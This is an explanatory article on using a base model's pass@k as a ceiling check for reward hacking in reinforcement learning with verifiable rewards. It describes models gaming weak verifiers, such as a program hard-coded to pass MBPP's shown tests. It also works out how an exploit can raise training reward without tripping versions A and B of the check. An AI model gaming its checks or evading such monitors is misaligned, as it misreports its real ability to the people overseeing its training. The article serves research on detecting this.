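# Base-model pass@k as a ceiling check on reinforcement learning training reward

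## Verifiable rewards, reward hacking and pass@k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like those marked right more likely.

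The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network (the reward model) scores each answer by predicting what people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaces the reward model with a verification function. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the function extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with the key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reasoning model that made the approach popular. DeepSeek's researchers graded by rule because they had found neural reward models susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. A compiler or an answer key looked much harder to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes that belief as widespread and lists many ways checkers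 fail.

### One training step

The base model in an RLVR run is the saved model that training starts from. Many researchers reserve the term for a model that has only been pretrained on raw text, but in the wider sense it can be any starting point, including a model already fine-tuned on instructions or worked solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares RLVR-trained models with purely pretrained starting points in mathematics and with fine-tuned ones in coding.

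At each step, the trainer draws a problem and samples a group of answers from the current model. Each complete answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A grading program, the verifier, gives each rollout a verdict of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). An update rule then uses the verdicts to change the model's weights.

A common update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. If a group of G rollouts earns verdicts $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout i is

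$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group average. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method caps how much a single update can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

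Suppose the verifier accepts two rollouts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight, that rollout gets about +2.65. The rarer accepted answers are within a group, the more strongly the update reinforces each one, and it reinforces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts as much as a right one. Every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so muddled reasoning that leads to an accepted answer is reinforced as much as sound reasoning.

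When every rollout in a group gets the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *RePO* (2025) links this weakness to problems that are far too easy or far too hard. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight rollouts contains an accepted one only about 8% of the time, and a group of 64, the size used in DeepSeekMath, contains one about 47% of the time. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing at any group size, at least until training on other problems has changed the model.

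*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO converges to a higher success rate than the reference model's. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### Wrong answers that earn the reward

The deployed verifier is the grader, possibly faulty, that assigns the reward during training. The trusted verifier is a stricter program, or a careful human, whose judgement serves as the standard of correctness. That standard depends on the goal. Gupta and Joshi note that someone who wants valid reasoning will count a right final answer as an error if flawed steps led to it.

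A false positive is a wrong answer that the deployed verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, as when a string-matching checker refuses "0.5" because the key reads "1/2". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give each error its own rate. The distinction matters because false negatives lower the reward relative to the model's true success rate, while false positives raise it. Only false positives can therefore make a run look better than it is.

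A simple case comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), which introduced MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with three tests each. Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. A program that deletes every occurrence is wrong but passes all three tests, because no test string contains the character more than twice.

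| Input | Correct output | Output of the wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| "hello", remove "l" | "heo" | "heo" |
| "abcda", remove "a" | "bcd" | "bcd" |
| "PHP", remove "P" | "H" | "H" |
| "hellolloll", remove "l" (added later) | "helollol" | "heoo" |

Every solution the researchers sampled from their best model made this mistake. To see how common such cases were, they wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems. The model solved 33 of the 50 according to the original tests but only 29 according to both sets, which suggests that roughly 12% of the apparent solutions were false. This estimate rests on four problems, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

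That model had no RLVR training, and its faulty programs came from ordinary sampling. If the three weak tests determined the reward, every rollout on task 11 would pass and every advantage would be zero, so GRPO would not correct the mistake.

A different MBPP task shows how training could make the problem worse. It asks whether a number belongs to the Woodall sequence (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, ...). The prompt shows the three tests, and only the test for 383 expects "true". The model wrote a program that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. The researchers found such hard-coding rare. But if one hard-coded program passed and seven honest attempts failed, the hard-coded program would receive the advantage of +2.65 worked out above. The same trick works on any problem whose prompt shows its tests.

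Reward hacking occurs when training raises the deployed verifier's reward through false positives instead of correct solutions. The idea predates RLVR. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which covers any case where optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the idea to language models by splitting the probability of acceptance into the probability of a correct answer and the probability of an accepted wrong one. The sum is exact because the paper assumes no false negatives. The reward depends only on this sum, so it can rise while the model gets worse at the task. For example, if a model went from 28% correct and 2% accepted-but-wrong to 20% correct and 30% accepted-but-wrong, its reward would climb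 from 0.30 to 0.50.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect reward hacking from the training record alone, however complete it is. Suppose two scenarios have the same problems, verifier, starting model and training algorithm, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the logs look the same, and any detector that uses only the logs raises an alarm equally often in both. Detecting hacking therefore requires something from outside the record, such as a trusted verifier's audit of some answers or an assumption about how far honest training can get. A ceiling taken from the base model rests on an assumption of this sort.

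### Success within k attempts

pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k rollouts is accepted. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, brought it into common use with Codex, an early code-writing model that they tested on 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

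For a single problem the formula takes one line. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) states pass@k for a set of problems as the mean of these values. In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from samples, using a formula that avoids the bias of substituting the observed success rate for p.

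Suppose a set has three problems: an easy one that the model solves half the time, a hard one that it solves once in a hundred attempts, and one that it cannot solve.

| Problem | p | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.924 |
| Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole set (mean) | | 0.170 | 0.383 | 0.641 |

The set's score more than triples between one attempt and 256 with no change in the model. Most of the rise up to 16 attempts comes from the easy problem, which is almost certain to be solved by then. Nearly all of the rise after that comes from the hard problem, which reaches a 50% chance of being solved at about 69 attempts. A problem starts to add noticeably to the score once k is of the order of 1/p, so the curve climbs steeply where many problems have a 1/p near the current k. The out-of-reach problem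 stays at zero for any k, so the set's score always stays below two thirds.

Pass@k has to be computed for each problem before it is averaged over the set. Putting the set's average success rate of 0.17 into the formula gives 0.949 at k = 16, when the true value is 0.383, because the easy problem raises the average without making the other problems more likely to be solved.

Success rates in real problem sets vary at least as widely as in this one. Chen and colleagues print three problems that a single Codex sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and the last would need about 140 attempts for even odds of a pass. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines sets with many problems this hard. On each problem, the gap between pass@k and 1 shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average gap over 128 competition mathematics problems shrinks much more slowly,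 following a power law, because problems with tiny success rates continue to be solved for the first time at large k. The pass@k curve for such a set has no obvious endpoint, so any ceiling read from it depends on the largest k sampled.

Pass@k also depends on the verifier. On MBPP's task 11, the same programs from the model have a pass@k of 1 for every k under the three original tests and 0 under the test with the longer string.

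### Training reward as a pass@1 figure

Training reward is the deployed verifier's mean verdict over the rollouts of the model being trained. The expected verdict on one rollout is that problem's p, so the average over rollouts and problems is the model's pass@1, the ordinary success rate, on the training problems. Unlike training reward, a benchmark score usually comes from problems kept out of training.

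The reward logged during training may need adjusting before it is compared with pass@k, because only the average of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts, without scaling or added terms, is a pass@1. Tulu 3 gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 10 from any answer that did not finish. DeepSeek-R1 added a reward for correct formatting, with the same weight as the one for accuracy.

For the three-problem set, training reward starts at 0.170. If training made the model solve the easy and the hard problem every time but did nothing for the one out of reach, the reward would end at 0.667, close to the base model's pass@256 of 0.641. This is why it makes sense to compare pass@1 after training with pass@k before it. With a large k, the base model's score approximates what training can reach by making existing solutions more frequent, which is most of what RLVR does according to Yue and colleagues.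 Perfect scores on the easy and the hard problem could not explain a training reward of 0.9 on the same set, so the verifier would have to be accepting answers to the problem that the base model never solves.

The check uses the base model's pass@k on the training problems as a ceiling on training reward. If reward rises above that ceiling, the model may be exploiting the verifier. Is this good evidence of hacking, and is it safe to stop worrying when reward stays below the ceiling?

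## The evidence that training mostly makes known solutions more likely

The ceiling check assumes that honest RLVR mostly raises the frequency of solutions the base model already finds occasionally. The best-known evidence for this comes from an April 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025.

Others saw this pattern before Yue and colleagues did. In 2024 *DeepSeekMath* plotted its model's pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, and the two curves met at a small k. DeepSeek's researchers suggested that training had raised the probability of correct answers already among the model's likely outputs, without improving its underlying ability. In a small experiment that Yue and colleagues cite, Dang and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and saw pass@k drop quickly and stay down.

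### Where the pass@k curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, the base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions came mainly from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that ran GRPO on GSM8K and on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and rewarded only correct answers. They also included two other trained models, Oat-Zero (7 billion parameters) and DAPO (32 billion), because both had done well on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

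Both models in a pair received the same questions and the same prompt. The prompt had no worked examples, which usually help a pretrained model answer in the expected form, so the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, two small contest sets.

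With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models' pass@k rose faster, and they overtook the trained models on all six mathematics benchmarks somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO started with leads of nearly 30% and also lost them as k grew.

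The same crossing appeared outside mathematics. A coding model trained with 832 steps of RLVR on 12,000 programming problems fell behind the instruction-tuned model it came from, and so did DeepCoder, a stronger coding model with 14 billion parameters. A vision model trained on geometry problems also showed the crossing on two visual mathematics benchmarks. The coding results matter because a program seldom passes a whole set of unit tests by guesswork, whereas a final number can be right by luck or after wrong reasoning.

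All of these comparisons used benchmarks, whereas the ceiling check concerns the problems a model trains on. In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues measured a model on its own training problems. They took the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH whose answers can be checked by a rule, and set aside 2,000 for training and 821 for testing. They trained the model with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem.

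| Omni-MATH training problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After 450 steps of GRPO | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Success on a single attempt more than quadrupled, while the share of problems solvable within 256 attempts fell by 2.9 points. The ceiling for this run is the base model's 67.2% success within 256 attempts. The trained model's single-attempt success finished 24.7 points below it, a difference Yue and colleagues call the sampling efficiency gap. The check would not have flagged this run, but the run stopped too far below the ceiling to show what happens when honest training reaches it.

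The table's averages also don't show which problems the model gained or lost. A drop of 2.9 points on 2,000 problems is a net loss of 58, which could come from gaining 20 problems and losing 78, or from gaining 500 and losing 558.

### Two claims that need different evidence

Discussions of these results often conflate two claims: that the trained model's pass@k falls below the base model's when k is large, and that the trained model rarely solves a problem that the base model can't solve in k attempts.

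The check needs the claim about newly solved problems. Let C be the ceiling. From the problems that the base model solved at least once, a trained model can earn at most C, by solving every one of them every time. Anything above C has to come from never-solved problems. If honest training makes a further share E of the whole set solvable, then

$$\text{pass@1 after training} \le C + E$$

This bound doesn't account for abilities lost in training. If a trained model can no longer do a fifth of what the base model could, its pass@k will be lower, but that drop gives no information about E.

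If training lowers the model's pass@k below the ceiling, its pass@1 must also be below the ceiling, because a model's pass@1 can't exceed its own pass@k. In such a run, the losses happened to outnumber the gains. A training method that forgot less would remove the gap between the trained model's pass@k and the ceiling without teaching the model to solve any new problems, and the check would then depend on E alone.

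The crossing curves and the Omni-MATH figures are averages, so they support the claim about falling pass@k, but estimating E requires examining each problem individually.

### Problems gained and lost

Yue and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and its SimpleRLZoo counterpart.

| Which model solved the problem | AIME24 (1,024 attempts) | MATH500 (128 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
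| Both | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Only the base model | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Only the trained model | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

On AIME24, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the 1.0% that only the trained model solved is five problems. The base model solved those five too when it got 1,024 attempts instead of 128. On a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

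Per-problem success rates on Minerva fit these counts. Training raised the success rate on many problems from 10% or 20% to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems with a success rate of zero. Yue and colleagues add in their conference slides that the trained model failed on the problems where the base model's accuracy was 0.

These numbers suggest that E is small, but the sets are tiny. AIME24 contains only seven problems that the base model never solved. Even if training made a quarter of such problems solvable, it would make none of the seven solvable about 13% of the time.

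Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, define a model's empirical support as the set of questions on which at least one of a fixed number of answers passes the verifier. They compare this set before and after RLVR. Questions in both sets count as preservation, questions only in the trained model's set as expansion, and questions only in the base model's set as shrinkage. The tests cover mathematics, science, coding, logic and factual questions. For most models they drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other tasks, far more than Yue and colleagues did.

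The table below shows six of their comparisons. The last two columns are ratios of their counts, and the "Gains as share of all questions" column gives E.

| Trained model | Questions | Never solved by base model | Gained | Lost | Gains as share of all questions | Gains as share of never-solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 3,404 | 841 | 48 | 175 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 3,404 | 633 | 28 | 56 | 0.8% | 4.4% |
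| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3,404 | 633 | 26 | 86 | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,950 | 509 | 8 | 23 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,950 | 453 | 16 | 23 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (256 attempts) | 1,547 | 682 | 83 | 104 | 5.4% | 12.2% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, which supports the claim about falling pass@k. The ceiling check, however, depends on the gains. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained for unusually long with extra measures to keep it exploring, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved in thousands of attempts, 39 of them outside mathematics. Even if it solved all 48 every time, its pass@1 could exceed the ceiling by at most 1.4 points.

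OLMo's figure is higher, but its base model had only 256 attempts per question. A base model that solves a question 0.3% of the time has about a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of OLMo's 83 gains are probably questions that its base model could already solve.

A separate experiment, also with 256 attempts, calls for similar caution. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, the training algorithm that shares its name with the model mentioned above. Of Minerva's 272 questions, the base model never solved 100. The trained model solved 12 of those but failed on 34 that the base model had solved. On MATH500, the trained model solved six of the 18 questions the base model had never solved.

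So training does sometimes let a model solve problems that the base model never solved in a few hundred attempts. E stays small on these benchmarks partly because the base model already solves most of the questions, and a harder training set would leave more room. The base model failed to solve 32.8% of the Omni-MATH training problems in 256 attempts. If honest training made 12% of those solvable, as on Minerva, the most it could achieve would rise from 67.2% to about 71%. If it made a third solvable, as on MATH500, the limit would be about 78%. These figures only give a sense of scale, because neither rate comes from problems that a model had trained on, and the MATH500 rate is based on 18 questions.

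Results varied by task when Wu and colleagues tested an earlier ProRL model on Reasoning Gym, a puzzle generator. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the base model in 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model led on one attempt, with 28% against 4%, but trailed after 1,024, with 30% against 40%. On three puzzle types, including a version of graph colouring with 20 vertices, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. The base model often wrote correct answers in a notation that the verifier would reject, so the researchers widened the accepted formats for it. Otherwise, questions it could answer would have counted as never solved.

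### Would the base model have written the same answers?

Yue and colleagues also looked at the text of the answers. Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts a given text. For an answer of T tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid \text{problem}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token given what came before. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means that it was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

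Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random, collected 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from its trained version, and computed the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The trained model's answers fell at the low end of the base model's own range, and their perplexity dropped further as training went on. They concluded that the base model would be quite likely to write such answers itself.

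This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because perplexity is an average per token. An answer with 100 tokens of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.5 under the base model, has a perplexity of 2. If the trained model writes the same reasoning and also copies 100 tokens of the question, which the base model predicts almost perfectly, the perplexity falls to about 1.41, even though the reasoning is no more likely than before. Trained reasoning models tend to restate the question and repeat themselves, so a low perplexity may reflect only that habit. The test also covers just two problems.

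Wu and colleagues avoid the problem of repetition by comparing perplexity on fixed text. They measured the perplexity of solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, under both the base model and ProRL. On olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of Sonnet's solutions fell from 1.65 under the base model to 1.38 under ProRL. On those that neither the base model nor ProRL solved, it rose from 5.98 to 9.55. Good solutions to the newly solved questions were thus already fairly predictable under the base model, which suggests that the training adds problems the base model could nearly solve. This comparison rests on only a handful of newly solved questions.

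### Distillation as a comparison

Pass@k at large k hardly moves under RLVR, but distillation shows that it can rise when a model learns something new. In distillation, a model learns by imitating long solutions that a stronger model has written. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Yue and colleagues compared the distilled model with the original and with Oat-Zero, an RLVR-trained version of the same original. The distilled model's curve lay well above the base model's at every k, and the RLVR curves showed no such rise.

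The comparison isn't entirely fair to RLVR, because the distilled model had a strong teacher. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by applying supervised fine-tuning and DAPO to the same starting model with the same dataset of mathematics problems. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning 36.0%, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning solved 28 questions that the base model had not, and DAPO solved 12. On four of six benchmarks, DAPO reduced the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts, while fine-tuning reduced it on none.

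Many training pipelines distill or fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. A pass@k ceiling measured before the distillation or fine-tuning will be too low, and the reward may then exceed it without any hacking.

### Objections to the evidence

One objection is that a model's pass@k can fall even when training has taught it to solve a problem the base model could not. Training concentrates a model on fewer approaches, which can lower pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B in 2% of attempts each and never solves C. Its pass@256 averages 0.66 over the three problems. After training, the model solves C every time but always tries the same failing approach on A and B, so its pass@256 falls to 0.33.

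Yue and colleagues tested whether lost variety in the trained model's output explains its drop in coverage. They raised its sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, which on AMC23 meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's scores improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, and they concluded that lost variety explains only part of the drop.

Their test may miss the kind of variety that matters, though, because a model can vary its wording and still reach the same answer each time. They matched token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are at each token. Wu and colleagues found that token entropy and the spread of final answers can move in opposite directions. Under ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

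The objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim about falling pass@k, but it weakens the claim the check depends on much less. Training reward measures pass@1, and a model doesn't need varied answers to score well on one attempt. If RLVR regularly taught models to solve new problems reliably, as with problem C, those problems would appear as gains in the counts above, regardless of what else the model had forgotten.

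Another objection comes from the same paper. In the Omni-MATH experiment, Yue and colleagues also tested the trained models on MATH500, which was not used in that training. The trained models kept their lead over the base model up to 256 attempts, most clearly with RLOO and Reinforce++, two alternatives to GRPO, so the claim about falling pass@k fails on this benchmark at the values of k tested. Extending the curves by eye puts the crossing somewhere between 500 and 1,000 attempts.

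It also implies some expansion, since a trained model can lead at pass@256 only if it gains more problems than it loses at that k. The expansion is small, because the base model solved 96% of MATH500 within 128 attempts in the problem-by-problem count above, which limits the lead to about four points. Breadth is the more serious concern, because commercial developers train on many problem sets at once. If practice on one set helps with another, real gains could add up in a way that a run on a single collection of 2,000 problems would not reveal.

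The models were also small and the runs short. Most models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the Omni-MATH run lasted 450 steps. Yue and colleagues tested one larger model, Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained with reinforcement learning alone and which performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1. With one attempt per problem, it solved about seven more AIME24 problems and eight more AIME25 problems than its base model, but this lead narrowed steadily as k grew. The researchers describe these tests as preliminary and don't count the problems the model gained or lost.

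Yue and colleagues increased exploration during training by raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it at large k.

In a longer run, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 300 steps of DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. By step 30 it had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22. By step 300 the gains had shrunk to 5, the losses had grown to 61, and pass@256 had dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%. On Minerva and the 2025 AIME problems, the model was ahead of its starting point at some checkpoints but behind it by the end. In this run, at least, further training did not enable the model to solve more problems.

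This evidence comes from open models of modest size, and other training recipes may behave differently. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025) compare these findings with several studies that report that training expands what a model can solve. They find that results depend heavily on how much the base model already covers and how many attempts each model gets.

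## Three ways to compare training reward with the base model

The upper limit behind the ceiling check comes from the sampling efficiency gap, which Yue and colleagues use to compare training algorithms. They take the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the best score that training could reach:

$$\Delta_{\text{SE}} = \text{pass@256 of the base model} - \text{pass@1 of the trained model}$$

A small gap means that training has turned most of the base model's occasional successes into reliable ones. Yue and colleagues trained on the 2,000 Omni-MATH problems with six algorithms, and the gap on the 821 held-out problems stayed above 40 points for all six. On the training problems, it ranged from 35.8 points for DAPO to 42.8 for ReMax, a simpler relative of GRPO. With longer training, GRPO's gap on the training problems narrowed from 41.1 points after 150 steps to 33.6 after 300 and 24.7 after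 450.

The ceiling check uses the same comparison for a different purpose. If training reward rises above the base model's pass@k, more frequent use of solutions the base model could already find can no longer explain all of the reward. The comparison can take at least three forms.

| Version | Comparison | Grader for the base model | Grader for the model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean training reward against pass@k over the whole set | Deployed verifier | Deployed verifier |
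| B | New passes on each never-solved problem | Deployed verifier | Deployed verifier |
| C | New passes on each never-solved problem | Trusted verifier | Deployed verifier |

### Version A: the average over the whole set

Version A flags a run when its mean training reward exceeds the base model's pass@k on the same problems. It needs only one number from each model, but the result depends heavily on k.

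At k = 1, the ceiling is the base model's ordinary success rate, which is 9.9% on the Omni-MATH training problems. Every successful run exceeds that, so version A would flag them all. At a large enough k, the ceiling would be 100%, and no run could exceed it. This is because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so with enough attempts the base model would produce an accepted answer to every problem that has one. Yue and colleagues remark that even picking tokens at random would do this with an astronomically large k.

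Between these extremes, at some k below 256, the ceiling reaches 42.5%, the trained model's success rate after 450 steps. With any smaller k, the check would flag the run even if no hacking took place.

Theory offers no natural value for k. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about training that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies the starting model's odds of acceptance on each problem by $e^{1/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so if the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model solves it 96% of the time. On a set with many such problems, an honest run that reached the optimum would exceed any ceiling based on a few hundred attempts.

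Real runs usually stop far short of this, because the update directly reinforces an answer only if the model produces it during training. This suggests setting k near the number of attempts the run makes at each problem. In the Omni-MATH run, each step drew 128 problems with eight rollouts each, so 450 steps gave each of the 2,000 problems about 230 rollouts. The ceiling's 256 attempts are close to that number, so 256 is a sensible choice here. It is still a convention, because training on other problems can improve the model's chances on a problem it has yet to solve.

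### An exploit that version A misses

Suppose the model in this run also learned an exploit, a way of getting the deployed verifier to accept a wrong answer. The example uses the trained model's pass@1 of 42.5% in place of its training reward. The two probably differ somewhat, because Yue and colleagues measured pass@1 at temperature 0.6 and sampled the training rollouts at 1.0.

Suppose the exploit appears in 30% of the attempts that would otherwise fail. Those failures make up 57.5% of all attempts, so the reward rises by 17.25 points to about 59.8%. More than a quarter of the accepted answers are now wrong, but the reward is still below the 67.2% ceiling, so version A does not flag the run.

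More generally, let R be the honest reward, C the ceiling and x the share of would-be failures on which the model uses the exploit. The reward becomes R + x(1 − R), which exceeds the ceiling only when

$$x > \frac{C - R}{1 - R}$$

For this run the threshold is 24.7/57.5, or about 43%. After 150 steps, when the honest success rate was 26.1%, it would have been about 56%. Hacking can therefore raise the reward by as much as the sampling efficiency gap without being flagged, and that gap is largest early in training.

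### Version B: problem by problem

Version B checks individual problems instead of an average. It takes the never-solved problems, where the deployed verifier accepted none of the base model's rollouts, and flags any on which the verifier now accepts a rollout from the model in training. Of the 2,000 Omni-MATH training problems, about 656 were unsolved after 256 rollouts each.

Almost every honest attempt at these problems fails, so the model has many chances to use the exploit. If it does so on 30% of failures, the probability of at least one pass in eight rollouts is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, and Version B would flag about 618 of the 656 problems. The table gives results for other exploit rates. These calculations assume that honest training solves none of the 656 problems, that the exploit works equally well on all of them, and that rollouts are independent.

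| Share of would-be failures that use the exploit | Training reward | Flag from version A? | Never-solved problems with a pass in eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.5% | No | 0 |
| 1% | 43.1% | No | 51 |
| 5% | 45.4% | No | 221 |
| 10% | 48.3% | No | 374 |
| 30% | 59.8% | No | 618 |
| 50% | 71.3% | Yes | 653 |

Training without exploits also produces some new passes. In the per-problem counts, training made 12% of the never-solved questions solvable in Minerva and a third in MATH500. The same rates would give between 79 and 219 new passes here. An exploit rate of 30% produces far more than that, but a rate of 5% produces about 219. A count of new passes therefore can't distinguish a rare exploit from substantial real learning.

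The count also depends on how many rollouts it covers. Over the whole run, with about 230 rollouts per problem, even a 1% exploit rate would produce at least one pass on 90% of the never-solved problems. But the base model would also solve some of them by luck in another 230 attempts, because a score from 256 attempts has sampling error.

Version B reduces the number of answers to read, but someone still has to read those on the flagged problems. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor working from the training record alone can guarantee the right label for even one accepted answer. For any such monitor and any accepted answer, some assignment of right and wrong labels is consistent with the record but makes the monitor err at least half the time.

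It doesn't flag new passes on the other 1,344 problems, because the base model has already passed each of them at least once. An exploit that worked only on those problems could raise the reward to 67.2% without triggering a flag in version A or version B.

### Version C: a trusted verifier for the base model

Version C also works problem by problem, but a trusted verifier grades the base model's rollouts, while the deployed verifier still grades those of the model in training. A problem counts as never-solved if the base model gave no correct answer to it, even if the deployed verifier accepted some wrong answers.

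This matters when the base model already uses the exploit occasionally. Suppose the base model writes the hard-coded program for MBPP's Woodall task once in 256 attempts and never writes a correct one, and training makes it write that program every time. The task isn't on version B's list because the deployed verifier accepted one of the base model's attempts. It is on version C's list, so the trained model's passes raise a flag.

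The drawback of version C is that it can raise flags before training starts, because the deployed verifier may already accept some of the base model's wrong answers. These errors aren't evidence that training taught the model anything.

Figures from *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) show how large this effect can be. Fetanat sampled 128 answers to each of 421 Python problems from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A larger language model, which judged the code without running it, accepted at least one answer on 409 problems, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 186. With the judge as deployed verifier and the tests as trusted verifier, version B would track 12 never-solved problems and version C would track 235. The untrained model would already have an answer accepted by the judge on at least 223 of those 235.

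But much of this difference comes from faulty tests. MBPP's prompts leave out the function name that the tests call, so a correct program that uses another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the share of MBPP problems solved within 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%, an increase of 172 problems. Version C's list includes problems that the base model can solve if the trusted verifier rejects correct answers.

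In mathematics, the trusted verifier may have to be a person who reads the reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems their base model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one accepted answer with sound reasoning. On AIME24, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the hardest problems left, 5 of 6 had at least one accepted answer with sound reasoning, excluding one ambiguous case. Checking the reasoning would therefore have given a slightly lower ceiling than checking only the final answers, though these samples are tiny.

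The closest published work to version C is an audit in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers to each MBPP task from a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran them against the original test suite, which has about three tests per task, and MBPP+, which has about 105. A task's leakiness is the share of answers passing the original tests that fail MBPP+. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests as the reward.

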